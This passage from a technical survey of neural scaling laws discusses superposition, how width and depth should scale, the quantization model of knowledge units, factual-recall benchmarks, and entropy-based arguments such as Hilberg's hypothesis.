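Liu, Liu and Gore applied the theory to four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output matrix, which holds one vector per token and converts the model's final vector into scores. There were far more tokens than dimensions, yet every token's vector had a length well above zero, which indicates strong superposition. Token frequencies had an exponent close to 1, well within the range where the toy model gives 1/m. The average squared overlap also fell roughly as 1/m, though with considerable scatter.

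They then fitted the models' losses on four text collections with a single power law in width, plus a separate constant for each model family on each collection. The width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they converted the size exponent of 0.35 into a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06, using the rate at which parameters grew with width.

Both numbers are close to 1, but neither measures the effect of width alone. The wider models in these families were generally deeper too, and the fitted formula has no depth term, so the exponent describes the combined effect of width and depth. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the depth part of the loss should fall at a similar rate if engineers choose sensible model shapes.

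Shi and colleagues object that the matching exponent doesn't establish the mechanism. The measurements of interference cover only the output matrix, not the middle layers, where a model presumably represents many things other than tokens. Treating tokens as the features is also an assumption. The survey calls for experiments that change the width or the feature statistics and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

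Random vectors would also have squared overlaps of 1/m, so the overlap measurement is only weak evidence that interference between token vectors causes the loss. It does confirm that the vectors spread out over the available space. Independent random fluctuations in a wide network can also produce a 1/m law. The toy model's main contribution is to show that the loss can follow a power law even when the feature frequencies don't.

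### From width and depth to parameters

Suppose that width and depth each contribute an inverse law, so that the part of the loss due to limited size is

S = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ.

With N = 12m²ℓ parameters, choosing the width fixes the depth at ℓ = N/(12m²), and

S = c_m/m + 12c_ℓm²/N.

A larger m reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives N = 24c_ℓm³/c_m, and replacing N with 12m²ℓ gives the best shape:

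m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ).

At this shape, c_m/m is exactly twice c_ℓ/ℓ, so width accounts for two thirds of the size-limited loss and depth for one third. This is because making a model 1 percent wider adds about 2 percent more parameters, while making it 1 percent deeper adds only 1 percent. The increase in width therefore has to reduce the loss by twice as much to justify the extra parameters.

The best ratio of width to depth doesn't depend on N, so both should grow as the cube root of N. Substituting back gives

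S = 3^(4/3) c_m^(2/3) c_ℓ^(1/3) / N^(1/3).

Halving the loss takes twice the width and twice the depth, and so eight times as many parameters. This explains a small exponent without reference to rare facts or difficult data.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, estimated c_m = 381 and c_ℓ = 2.98 from the Chinchilla runs, which puts the best ratio of width to depth at about 64. A model with a width of 2,048 and 32 layers has this ratio and 1.6 billion parameters. Its width term is 0.19 nats and its depth term is 0.09, for a total of 0.28. The table shows what fraction of this model's size-limited loss would remain after adding parameters in each of three ways.

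| Parameters multiplied by | Best shape | Width alone | Depth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

For one doubling, the choice of shape hardly matters. The best shape lowers the loss by 0.058 nats, and adding only depth lowers it by 0.047. Over larger increases the choice matters a great deal, because increasing either depth or width alone can never remove the loss term that depends on the other. Someone who added only layers would see the loss level off and might mistake that level for the irreducible loss.

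The formula also explains why moderate changes in shape make little difference. At a fixed number of parameters, a ratio half or double the best one raises the size-limited loss by only 5 or 6 percent.

The same calculation works for other exponents. If the width term falls as 1/m^a and the depth term as 1/ℓ^b, the size exponent at the best shape is

1/(2/a + 1/b).

With a = 1, averaging across layers (b = 1) gives an exponent of 0.33, and fully trained refinement (b = 3) gives 0.43. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 is closer to 0.33. This comparison assumes that the models had the best balance of width and depth at each size.

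### The hypothesis of fixed exponents

Liu and Gore go further and propose that all current language models share the same exponents: 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training time. Changes to the data or the architecture would alter only the coefficients. When a model sees each token once, they argue, the amount of data D can stand in for training time, so

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀.

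They also derive how the reducible loss should divide among its sources when a fixed amount of computation is used optimally. Computation is about 6ND, so with computation fixed, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent less data. The loss from limited model size falls as the inverse cube root of N, and the loss from limited training falls as the inverse cube root of D, so their sum is lowest when the two are equal. Half the reducible loss then comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Doubling the depth of such a model would remove only a twelfth of its reducible loss.

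The paper tests the hypothesis on three sets of models:

| | Runs or models used | Best width/depth ratio | Exponents when left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 of 8 models for width and depth | 37 ± 7 | training time 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | 64 ± 6 | width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | not measurable | size 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.349 ± 0.009 |

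For Pythia, the evidence on width and depth is limited. The researchers estimated the loss each model would reach with unlimited training, then fitted three constants to six of these estimates. They describe the result as less conclusive than the one for training time. Farseer, a family of models from another scaling study, has far more runs, but its width and depth grow in exact proportion. All combinations of width and depth exponents that give the same dependence on N therefore fit equally well, so Farseer can test the cube-root law but not the separate laws behind it. When the size exponent is left free in the Farseer fit, it is three standard errors below the one third that the cube-root law predicts.

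Chinchilla provides the best evidence of the three. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* reports that the earlier fit used 203 runs and gave a depth exponent of 1.2 and a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08. The newer fit kept more of the runs and gave a width exponent of 0.87 ± 0.06, two standard errors below 1, so the result depends on which runs are included. Liu and Gore removed the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, choosing these cutoffs to minimize the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients. Excluding barely trained models is sensible, since the formula should hold only for large and well-trained ones, but choosing the cutoffs this way also tends to favour data that agree with the formula.

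The real Chinchilla models also departed from the recommended shape, since their depth grew only as about the 0.67 power of width. For models scaled this way, the width term should fall as the 0.37 power of N and the depth term as the 0.25 power. With the width exponent given twice the weight, these average to about a third, so over a limited range the sum would still resemble the predicted cube-root law. The match to Chinchilla's size exponent therefore fits the theory, but doesn't confirm that the models had the best shape.

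The formula seems less accurate for models with few layers. Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer model of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of their 48-layer model of width 1,600, a gap of at most 0.07 nats. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the formula predicts a gap of 0.29 nats, because the shallow model's depth term is 0.43 nats larger and its greater width makes up for only about a third of that. The two studies used different training text, but the difference is probably too small to explain a fourfold error. The 1/ℓ law may not hold for networks as shallow as 6 layers.

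The two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues provide a test of the width law. At fixed depth, the number of parameters in the layers grows as the square of the width m, so a 1/m law should give a size exponent of 0.5. With standard training settings, they measured an average of 0.35, well below that. With settings adjusted to the width, they found a preliminary value of about 0.5, which agrees with the theory. If that value holds up, the standard settings may have hidden the true width law, but the exponent would also depend on the training settings.

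Liu defends the simple sum by arguing that interactions between the terms shrink faster than the terms themselves. For example, a poor representation might make each layer's computation harder, but this effect could shrink as 1/(mℓ). The argument is reasonable but untested. Videau and colleagues found a strong interaction between model size and data, which suggests that existing models may not be large enough to ignore these interactions. Liu and Gore present fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

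### Should width grow faster than depth?

The theory's most practical prediction is that the best ratio of width to depth is constant, but several studies disagree. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that width should grow as the 0.34 power of compute and depth as only the 0.12 power. They trained 30 transformers of up to 7 billion parameters and say that too much depth weakens the training signal before it reaches the early layers. Their rule of thumb is that the number of layers should be at most about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width.

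Recommended depths for a model of a given size differ widely. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers. For a model of that size, the fixed-exponent formula with Chinchilla coefficients gives about 150 layers and a width of 9,800. Levine and colleagues recommend 80 layers, and Fahim and Karim suggest 24.

The exponents in *The Depth Delusion*, 0.34 for width and 0.12 for depth, don't come from its experiments. Its derivation sets the penalty for excess depth to zero, which leaves a loss that depends only on the number of parameters and the amount of data. The formula therefore can't favour one combination of width and depth over another with the same number of parameters. The derivation also uses the exponents from the 2020 scaling study, but entering them in its final formulas gives 0.28 for both width and depth.

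The experiments are more useful. The best model at about 1 billion parameters had a width-to-depth ratio of 75, and the best at 3 billion had a ratio of 61, both close to the 64 from the Chinchilla fit. The best 3-billion-parameter model had 40 layers, twice as many as the rule of thumb allows. The comparison at 7 billion parameters included only two shapes.

The next table compares the measured losses at 1 billion parameters with those the fixed-exponent formula gives, using the coefficients Liu and Gore fitted to Chinchilla. Each number shows how much the loss exceeds that of the 24-layer model.

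| Layers | Width | Measured (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| 24 | 1,792 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 0.157 | 0.073 |

The formula predicts the right shape and predicts the 48-layer result well, which is encouraging because its coefficients came from different models and text. It overestimates how much having few layers hurts performance, as it did for the 6-layer model, and underestimates the harm from having very many, by about half at 80 layers.

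Training settings probably account for much of that disadvantage. Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape. *Don't be lazy* (2025) tested CompleteP, a method that adjusts training to both width and depth, and found that models with a ratio of only about 10 stayed close to the best loss for their compute. The 80-layer model in the table has a ratio of 13. Settings that suit shallow models can make deep models look worse than they would with settings adjusted for depth.

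The claim that added layers raise the loss rests mainly on models of width 512. At that width, the loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, rose to 3.468 with 24, and dropped to 3.441 with 32. Each shape was trained only once, so the small difference between 16 and 32 layers could be chance. The comparisons at larger sizes kept the parameter count roughly constant, so every deeper model was also narrower, and part of its higher loss must come from being narrower.

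These runs are also one of the few tests of width at a fixed depth. With 16 layers, widening the model from 256 to 512 lowered the loss by 0.494 nats. A 1/m law then predicts a further drop of 0.247 from 512 to 1,024 and 0.082 from 1,024 to 1,536. The measured drops were 0.307 and 0.079. The agreement is reasonable for four single runs, but four runs are too few to exclude other exponents. The depth series fits a 1/ℓ law less well. The drop of 0.108 nats from 8 to 16 layers implies a drop of 0.43 from 2 to 4 layers, but the measured drop was only 0.15.

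Other studies disagree even on whether width or depth should grow faster. In *Don't be lazy*, the best ratio of width to depth rose with scale under every training method tested. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, found that this ratio grew roughly as the square root of N, which means adding width at a nearly constant depth. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 152 shapes of small language model, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and found that depth should grow faster. The best depth grew as the 0.46 power of N and the best width as the 0.27 power, whereas the fixed-exponent theory predicts one third for both.

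Each result has limits. Sun and colleagues used models that read text byte by byte, changed the proportions within layers to keep parameter counts equal, and didn't tune training separately for each depth. The exponents for width and depth could also really differ. If the width and depth terms fall as 1/m^a and 1/ℓ^b, the best depth grows as the a/b power of width, so the best ratio of depth to width is constant only if a and b are equal. In the theory of Bordelon and colleagues, the data determine both exponents, and there is no general reason for them to match.

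The best shape is weak evidence on this question because the loss changes so little near it. In the 1.6-billion-parameter example, doubling the ratio raises the loss by only 0.016 nats. If the learning rate or the random starting weights slightly favored one shape, the effect could outweigh that difference and shift the apparent optimum by a factor of two. Widening models at several fixed depths, with training tuned for each shape, would measure the two exponents much more directly.

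## Spending parameters on ever rarer knowledge

The long-tail argument concerns how many things a network represents, whereas averaging and interference concern how accurately it handles the things it already represents. A small model learns that "time" usually follows "Once upon a". A much larger one may also learn the year a provincial museum opened, which improves its predictions in very few documents. Storing that year might take as many parameters as storing the phrase, but it lowers the average loss far less.

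To turn this into a scaling law, suppose that knowledge comes in separate units, each either learned or not. Suppose also that each unit takes up the same number of parameters, C, and that a model learns the most frequently used units first. A model with N parameters then holds the n = N/C most frequently used units. If each missing unit adds the same loss whenever a prediction depends on it, the reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the missing units.

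### Two tails and two curves

Let the k-th most common unit come up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), which is a form of Zipf's law. Write ζ(1+a) for the sum of k^(−(1+a)) over all k. The share of the reducible loss that remains after n units is

R(n)/R(0) = (sum of k^(−(1+a)) over all k > n) / ζ(1+a) ≈ n^(−a) / (a ζ(1+a)),

where the last step replaces the sum with an integral. Since n is N/C, the loss falls as N^(−a), just as it fell with width under weak superposition. The cost C only shifts the curve sideways.

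If frequencies fall as 1/k instead, their sum grows without limit, so the list of units has to end somewhere. With M units in total, the sum is close to ln M, and

R(n)/R(0) ≈ ln(M/n) / ln M = 1 − ln n / ln M.

This is a true logarithm, which reaches zero when the model has learned all M units.

The table shows both cases, the first with a billion units (M = 10^9) and the second with an endless list and a = 0.24, which is close to two rough estimates discussed below.

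| Units learned | Loss left, frequencies as 1/k | Loss left, frequencies as 1/k^1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.006 |

In the logarithmic case, the first thousand units remove a third of the loss, the next 999,000 another third, and the remaining 999 million the last third. In the other case, the first thousand units remove 83 percent, and each further tenfold increase leaves 58 percent of the remaining loss. Changing the frequency exponent from 1 to 1.24 is enough to produce this difference, so the argument predicts little unless someone can measure the exponent accurately and independently of the loss curve.

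### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the argument its best-known form in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They call the units "quanta", after Max Planck's packets of energy, and they began with an artificial problem that satisfies the assumptions. Each input was a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits was a 1, and its position selected one of 500 tasks. Each task was to decide whether three particular bits among the other 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequency of the i-th task was proportional to i^(−1.4), so the theory predicts a size exponent of 0.4.

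The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. The average loss fell roughly as a power law, but the loss on any one task stayed flat and then dropped once the network was large enough. Larger networks solved more tasks, approximately from most to least frequent. A smooth curve can therefore be the average of many sudden improvements.

Even here the predicted exponents were only roughly right. When Michaud and colleagues varied a, the measured size exponent was lower than predicted for small values of a and higher for large ones. They suggest that a network's size affects both how well it trains and how much it can hold. For training time, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 at a = 0.4, but they measured 0.45, because rare tasks needed less extra training than they had assumed.

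Language models fit the theory less well. The researchers measured the loss of Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as expected if the prediction depended on a single unit. For most tokens it dropped at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many units, but gradual learning without any units would look much the same. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

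To look for units directly, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. For each token they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that the model predicts them by the same mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of places where the model had to continue a numerical sequence. They used the size of each group to estimate how often the model uses that skill.

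Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group, size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of 1.24. The average loss of the first six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a frequency exponent of 1.083. Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more and consider 1.24 and 1.083 compatible.

An uncertainty of 0.2 is too wide for a real test. It allows frequency exponents from 1.04, which gives a nearly logarithmic curve, to 1.44, which gives a steeper power law than Chinchilla's. The method is also biased. On the parity tasks, where the true exponent was 1.4, it gave about 1.1. And the smallest model already predicted the grouped tokens almost perfectly, whereas the scaling exponent depends on the rarer units that only larger models learn.

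The target value is doubtful too. The exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit without a floor, and omitting the floor nearly halved the exponent when Barkeshli and colleagues tried it on Pythia. Doubling 0.083 would raise the expected frequency exponent to about 1.17, and using the refitted Chinchilla exponent would raise it to 1.35. The measured 1.24 lies between these values, so the mismatch may come from the researchers' scaling fit as much as from their clustering.

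The theory also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on clustering. If a model needs to see a unit some fixed number of times before learning it, then D training tokens are enough for about D^(1/(1+a)) units, and the loss from limited data falls with an exponent of a/(1+a), which should always be smaller than the size exponent a. The original Chinchilla fit gave 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, reasonably close to the 0.25 predicted for data. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, but the theory predicts 0.26 for data. Michaud and colleagues judged the published exponents too messy to settle the matter, but the later correction counts against this version of the theory.

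A smaller complication is that missing units may not all add the same loss each time they are needed. A model that hasn't learned a rare word's context can still predict the word from its overall frequency p, which gives a loss of −ln p, and this is higher for rarer words. Michaud and colleagues show that this multiplies the power law by a slowly growing logarithmic term. With a = 0.24 and a million units learned, the exponent measured from the loss curve would be 0.19, and anyone who used it to infer the frequency exponent would get 1.19 instead of 1.24.

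### A moving frontier

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) generalize the argument so that it no longer depends on what the units are or on each one taking a fixed number of parameters. They write the reducible loss as the sum of p_k q_k over all patterns k, where p_k is a pattern's frequency and q_k runs from 1 (unlearned) to 0 (mastered). They assume that the network always learns common patterns at least as well as rare ones, and that few patterns are half-learned at any time. If patterns are ranked from most to least common, a fairly sharp frontier then separates the learned from the unlearned, and the loss depends only on the frontier's rank. More parameters, more data or longer training all move the frontier towards rarer patterns, at different rates.

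For model size, they assume that the frontier moves as N^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The loss then falls as

N^(−γa).

The quantization model is the case γ = 1. The extra factor makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because Zou and colleagues don't derive γ. A size exponent of 0.34 could come from a = 0.34 and γ = 1, or from a = 0.68 and γ = 0.5.

Zou and colleagues' own test shows that γ matters. Networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units learned to reproduce 1,000 tokens whose frequencies fell with an exponent of 1.5. The frontier advanced only as the 0.53 power of the parameter count, which was proportional to the number of hidden units. By the formula, that gives a loss exponent of 0.27, whereas a fixed number of parameters per pattern would give 0.5. Every network trained for 10,000 steps, so unfinished training may have held back the larger ones. The predictions for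 dataset size, which don't involve γ, were within 0.03 of the measured exponents for all five frequency distributions tested. Because the task was designed so that learning one token didn't affect learning any other, the results can't show whether language divides up in this way.

### Does each unit cost the same?

The simplest version of the argument requires capacity to grow in proportion to parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two estimates of that capacity. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter using synthetic facts, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. A founding year within a 500-year range contains about 9 bits, so storing it would take four or five parameters at the lower figure and two or three at the higher one, not counting whatever the model needs to recognize the institution. Both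 figures estimate full capacity, which a model trained on ordinary text may not reach.

Factual capacity also seems hard to improve through better engineering. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on a test of obscure facts. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Published work found that general capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, which would have implied a rise of 1.3 points a month. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did. Both results would be expected if each fact takes up a certain amount of space.

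However, a constant number of bits per parameter means that each unit needs about the same number of parameters only if the units are about equally large. A procedure for long division presumably takes more bits to store than a date. If the k-th unit needs parameters in proportion to k^c, the first n units together need about n^(1+c), and the size exponent becomes a/(1+c). This is one way to get a γ below 1. Nobody has measured how the number of parameters a skill needs varies with its rarity in a language model, and the estimates in bits don't measure it either.

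### Do models learn common things first?

Citation counts offer a rough check on whether models learn common knowledge before rarer knowledge. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models to list scholarly references and checked which ones existed. The correct references had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. Across ten models from four families, the median fell roughly as model size to the power −0.35.

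The change is in the predicted direction, but its rate is hard to interpret. If capacity grows in proportion to size, the rarest reference that the 405-billion-parameter model can hold should be at least 50 times rarer than the rarest that the 8-billion-parameter model can hold. The median fell only threefold. But it covers only the references that the models listed, which were presumably skewed towards famous papers, so it is weak evidence about the rarest references they can hold.

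The fame of a person or place is an imperfect guide to whether a model knows a given fact about it. Li tested how often models recognized 345 computer scientists and found that citations and the h-index explained only about 35 percent of the variation. Models recognized researchers linked to widely used software much more often than their citations would suggest. For 78 institutions and places, English Wikipedia page views were a good predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Among the most prominent entities, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent. A well-known bridge may appear in thousands of documents, few of which mention the year it opened. Recall therefore seems to depend on how often the specific fact appears in the training data, which outsiders cannot count directly for most models.

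The assumption that units are independent is the weakest of the three. Michaud and colleagues note that skills may form a hierarchy, in which some are useless without others. For example, adding long numbers requires adding single digits. Frequency still gives the right order of learning unless a common skill depends on a rarer one, in which case the loss can stay flat until the model has learned both. Related facts may also share structure, which would let the model store later ones with fewer parameters.

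### How a test score becomes logarithmic

If capacity grows in proportion to N, so does the number of facts a model can store. Li cites a study by Lu and colleagues that found this linear growth. Yet scores on factual tests tend to rise with the logarithm of N. These findings are compatible because the score depends on how the test samples facts. Suppose there are M facts and a model knows the n most common. If the test samples all facts evenly, the score is n/M, which is proportional to N. If it draws the k-th most common fact with probability proportional to 1/k, each tenfold range of k supplies about the same number of questions, and the score is about ln n / ln M. A logarithmic score may therefore reflect how the questions were chosen rather than how often each fact is needed to predict text, which is what matters for test loss.

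Smith and colleagues made one of the most direct measurements of such a score. They asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked every reference, and the score, between 0 and 1, combined accuracy with relevance. Smith co-founded that service, so the other four authors oversaw a comparison with human reviewers. The service's verdicts matched the reviewers' in 94 percent of cases, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

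Across 16 dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average score rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. The fitted line accounted for 79% of the variation (R² = 0.79). In three of the four model families, each tenfold increase in size added 0.22 to 0.24 to the score. The fourth had a steeper slope, but it included one small model that produced almost no real references.

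A score can't rise past 1, so the researchers model the line as the middle of an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With N in billions and W for the number of works on a topic, their fit is

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ W − 5.19).

For climate change, this gives a score of 0.26 at 8 billion parameters and 0.81 at 405 billion. For rural school dropout, the scores are 0.04 and 0.35. Near a score of one half, the sigmoid is almost straight, so the score grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Near the top, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks as a power law, N^(−0.64). The researchers estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, far more than in any model they tested.

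The formula has R² = 0.60 over the 384 combinations of model and topic, and a plain logarithmic fit did nearly as well. Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with superposition, where a fact becomes retrievable once its signal exceeds the interference from other facts, but they chose the sigmoid because it is simple and bounded rather than deriving it. Their topics spanned nearly five orders of magnitude in rarity, which would tend to stretch the straight part of the curve.

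They also estimated a Zipf exponent of 1.23 from the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts, and consider it striking that Michaud and colleagues found 1.24. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the 1.24 is for groups of easy tokens in a small model rather than academic subjects, and has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Within the scholarly data, the exponent varied from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for narrow topics.

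Li's test, which has 1,311 usable questions in seven tiers of obscurity, gives a closer fit to a straight line. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). Accuracy is nearly saturated on the easiest tier even in small models, rises steeply with size on the middle tiers, and has barely begun to rise on the hardest in the largest models. Li explains the overall logarithmic trend, which the separate tiers don't follow, as the sum of seven S-shaped curves, each starting to rise at a larger model size than the one before.

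That explanation is right, but the design of the test largely determines the line. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model could answer it and the second could not. Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered and a larger one missed. The smallest reference model, with 0.5 billion parameters, should answer one of the seven tiers, and the fifth, with a trillion, should answer five. The sorting alone should therefore produce a rise of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase.

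Li acknowledges that the sorting inflates the reference models' own scores, and shows that the fit holds up when any one model is left out. That check doesn't remove the effect of spacing the tiers by model size. Models from 19 developers also lie close to one line, and this is stronger evidence that size predicts factual recall well, because most of those models played no part in the sorting. On SimpleQA, a factual test that Li did not design, scores for ten open models were also close to linear in log N, with R² = 0.90.

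### Facts that models store but can't recall

These tests count a fact as missing whenever the model fails to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from those a model had stored but couldn't recall, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original text leading up to a fact and had it either complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two of them in reverse (for instance, asking for the band that first played at a certain club instead of the club where the band first played).

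GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without writing out any reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. These models were only a few percentage points less likely to store rare facts than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. In this sample, then, models did worse on rare facts mostly because they had trouble retrieving them.

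The definitions account for some of the difference. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests that supplied helpful context, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly without that context. Li, who asked each question in one form, found that reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so its facts may be far from the rarest. Still, a logarithmic rise in recall can't be read simply as a rise in the number of stored facts. Scores also depend on a model's willingness to answer. On Li's test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in one of the harder tiers it declined to answer 85 percent of the questions, compared with 15 percent for the older model.

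The storage measurement is more relevant to test loss, because a language model also predicts each token with all the preceding text available. But Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model got it right in more than half of its gradable attempts. A model that gives the right continuation a probability of 0.6 passes that test and still has a loss of 0.51 nats. Raising the probability to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.11. A larger model can therefore have a lower loss on facts that a smaller one already stores. The long-tail argument leaves out this improvement because it treats each fact as either learned or not.

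## Information-theoretic arguments from the entropy of text

The long-tail argument requires dividing knowledge into separate facts and skills, which nobody knows how to do for real text. Information-theoretic arguments start instead from the total amount of information in a text. If that amount grows regularly as texts get longer, a model with limited storage must fall short of perfect prediction, and one can calculate by how much.

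### Entropy rate and Hilberg's hypothesis

The entropy H(t) of a text of t tokens is the average total surprise, in nats, of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every possible text. Early tokens are harder to predict because they have less text before them, so H(t)/t falls as t grows. Its limit h, called the entropy rate, is the surprise per token that remains even with unlimited context. The entropy rate is the theoretical counterpart of the irreducible loss.

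In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people guess English text. He proposed that H(t) grows as a power of t, with an exponent of about 0.5. That would make the entropy rate zero, so text would become almost perfectly predictable given enough context. The evidence was thin, since it covered only passages of up to 100 characters. The modern version of Hilberg's hypothesis allows a positive entropy rate:

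H(t) = ht + A t^β, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.8, a text ten times as long contains 6.3 times as much of the extra information in the second term, or 63 percent as much per token.

*L²M* (2025) states the hypothesis in terms of the information that the two halves of a text share. This is the entropy of each half added together, minus the entropy of the whole:

2A(t/2)^β − A t^β = A(2^(1−β) − 1) t^β.

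The steady part ht cancels, so this version doesn't require knowing h. It also gives the hypothesis a plain meaning, that the beginning of a long text keeps revealing more about the rest.

Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski estimated β in 2016 by compressing collections of text in six languages, the largest of which was 7.8 gigabytes. A compressed file can't on average be smaller than the entropy of the text. They found that β was about 0.8 and differed little between languages. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) interprets the entropy rate as the difficulty of predicting text and β as the difficulty of learning to predict it.

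But the size of a compressed file also reflects how slowly the compressor learns, which tends to make β look too large. Language models predict text better than these compressors, so they give tighter upper bounds on entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses them this way and finds that the models predict a growing share of characters with near certainty as the context gets longer.

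### An endless list of random bits

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects β to the scaling of language models. Its main example is an artificial source of text called the Santa Fe process, which starts with an endless list of bits, set in advance by coin flips and never changed. Each token names a randomly chosen position in the list and gives the bit stored there, for instance "position 3 holds a 1". The k-th most common position is chosen with probability proportional to k^(−1/β).

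No reader can predict which position will come next, and this permanent uncertainty is the entropy rate. The bit itself is a surprise only the first time its position appears, and that surprise is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A reader may not know a bit because the training text never mentioned it or because the reader had no room to store it. The table shows how often each happens when β = 0.8, which corresponds to a frequency exponent of 1.25.

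| Tokens read, or bits stored | Next bit unknown: limited reading, unlimited storage | Next bit unknown: limited storage, unlimited reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 15% |
| 1 million | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 billion | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The middle column falls as the number of tokens to the power −0.2, and the last column falls as storage to the power −0.25. A reader therefore needs 16 times as much storage to halve the loss from limited storage.

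Dębowski points out that both Hutter and Michaud et al. analysed essentially the same source. For this example, the entropy argument is therefore the long-tail argument, in which a model learns units of knowledge in order of frequency. The entropy argument adds a limit that applies to any model, however the model stores its knowledge.

### From Zipf's law to a limit on model size

Dębowski's derivation starts from Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^(−1/β). As in the quantization model, a text of t tokens covers roughly the t^β most common items, so the number of different items grows as t^β (Heaps' law). The chance that the next item is new falls as t^(β−1).

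This step is straightforward if each item is drawn independently. In real text, a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. Dębowski allows for some of this clustering by assuming that an item of frequency p recurs at any given distance with probability at most a constant times p^δ, where δ is no greater than 1. The rate of new items then falls no faster than t^(−(1−β)/δ). With β = 0.8, this bound is t^(−0.4) when δ = 0.5, which is much weaker than the t^(−0.2) bound when δ = 1.

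The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis requires new items to bring new information. Dębowski assumes that a text can be separated, like the Santa Fe process, into references and the facts they refer to. The facts must be independent of the order in which the text mentions them, and each must contain at least a fixed amount of information that the others don't contain. The extra information in the text then grows at least as fast as the number of different items.

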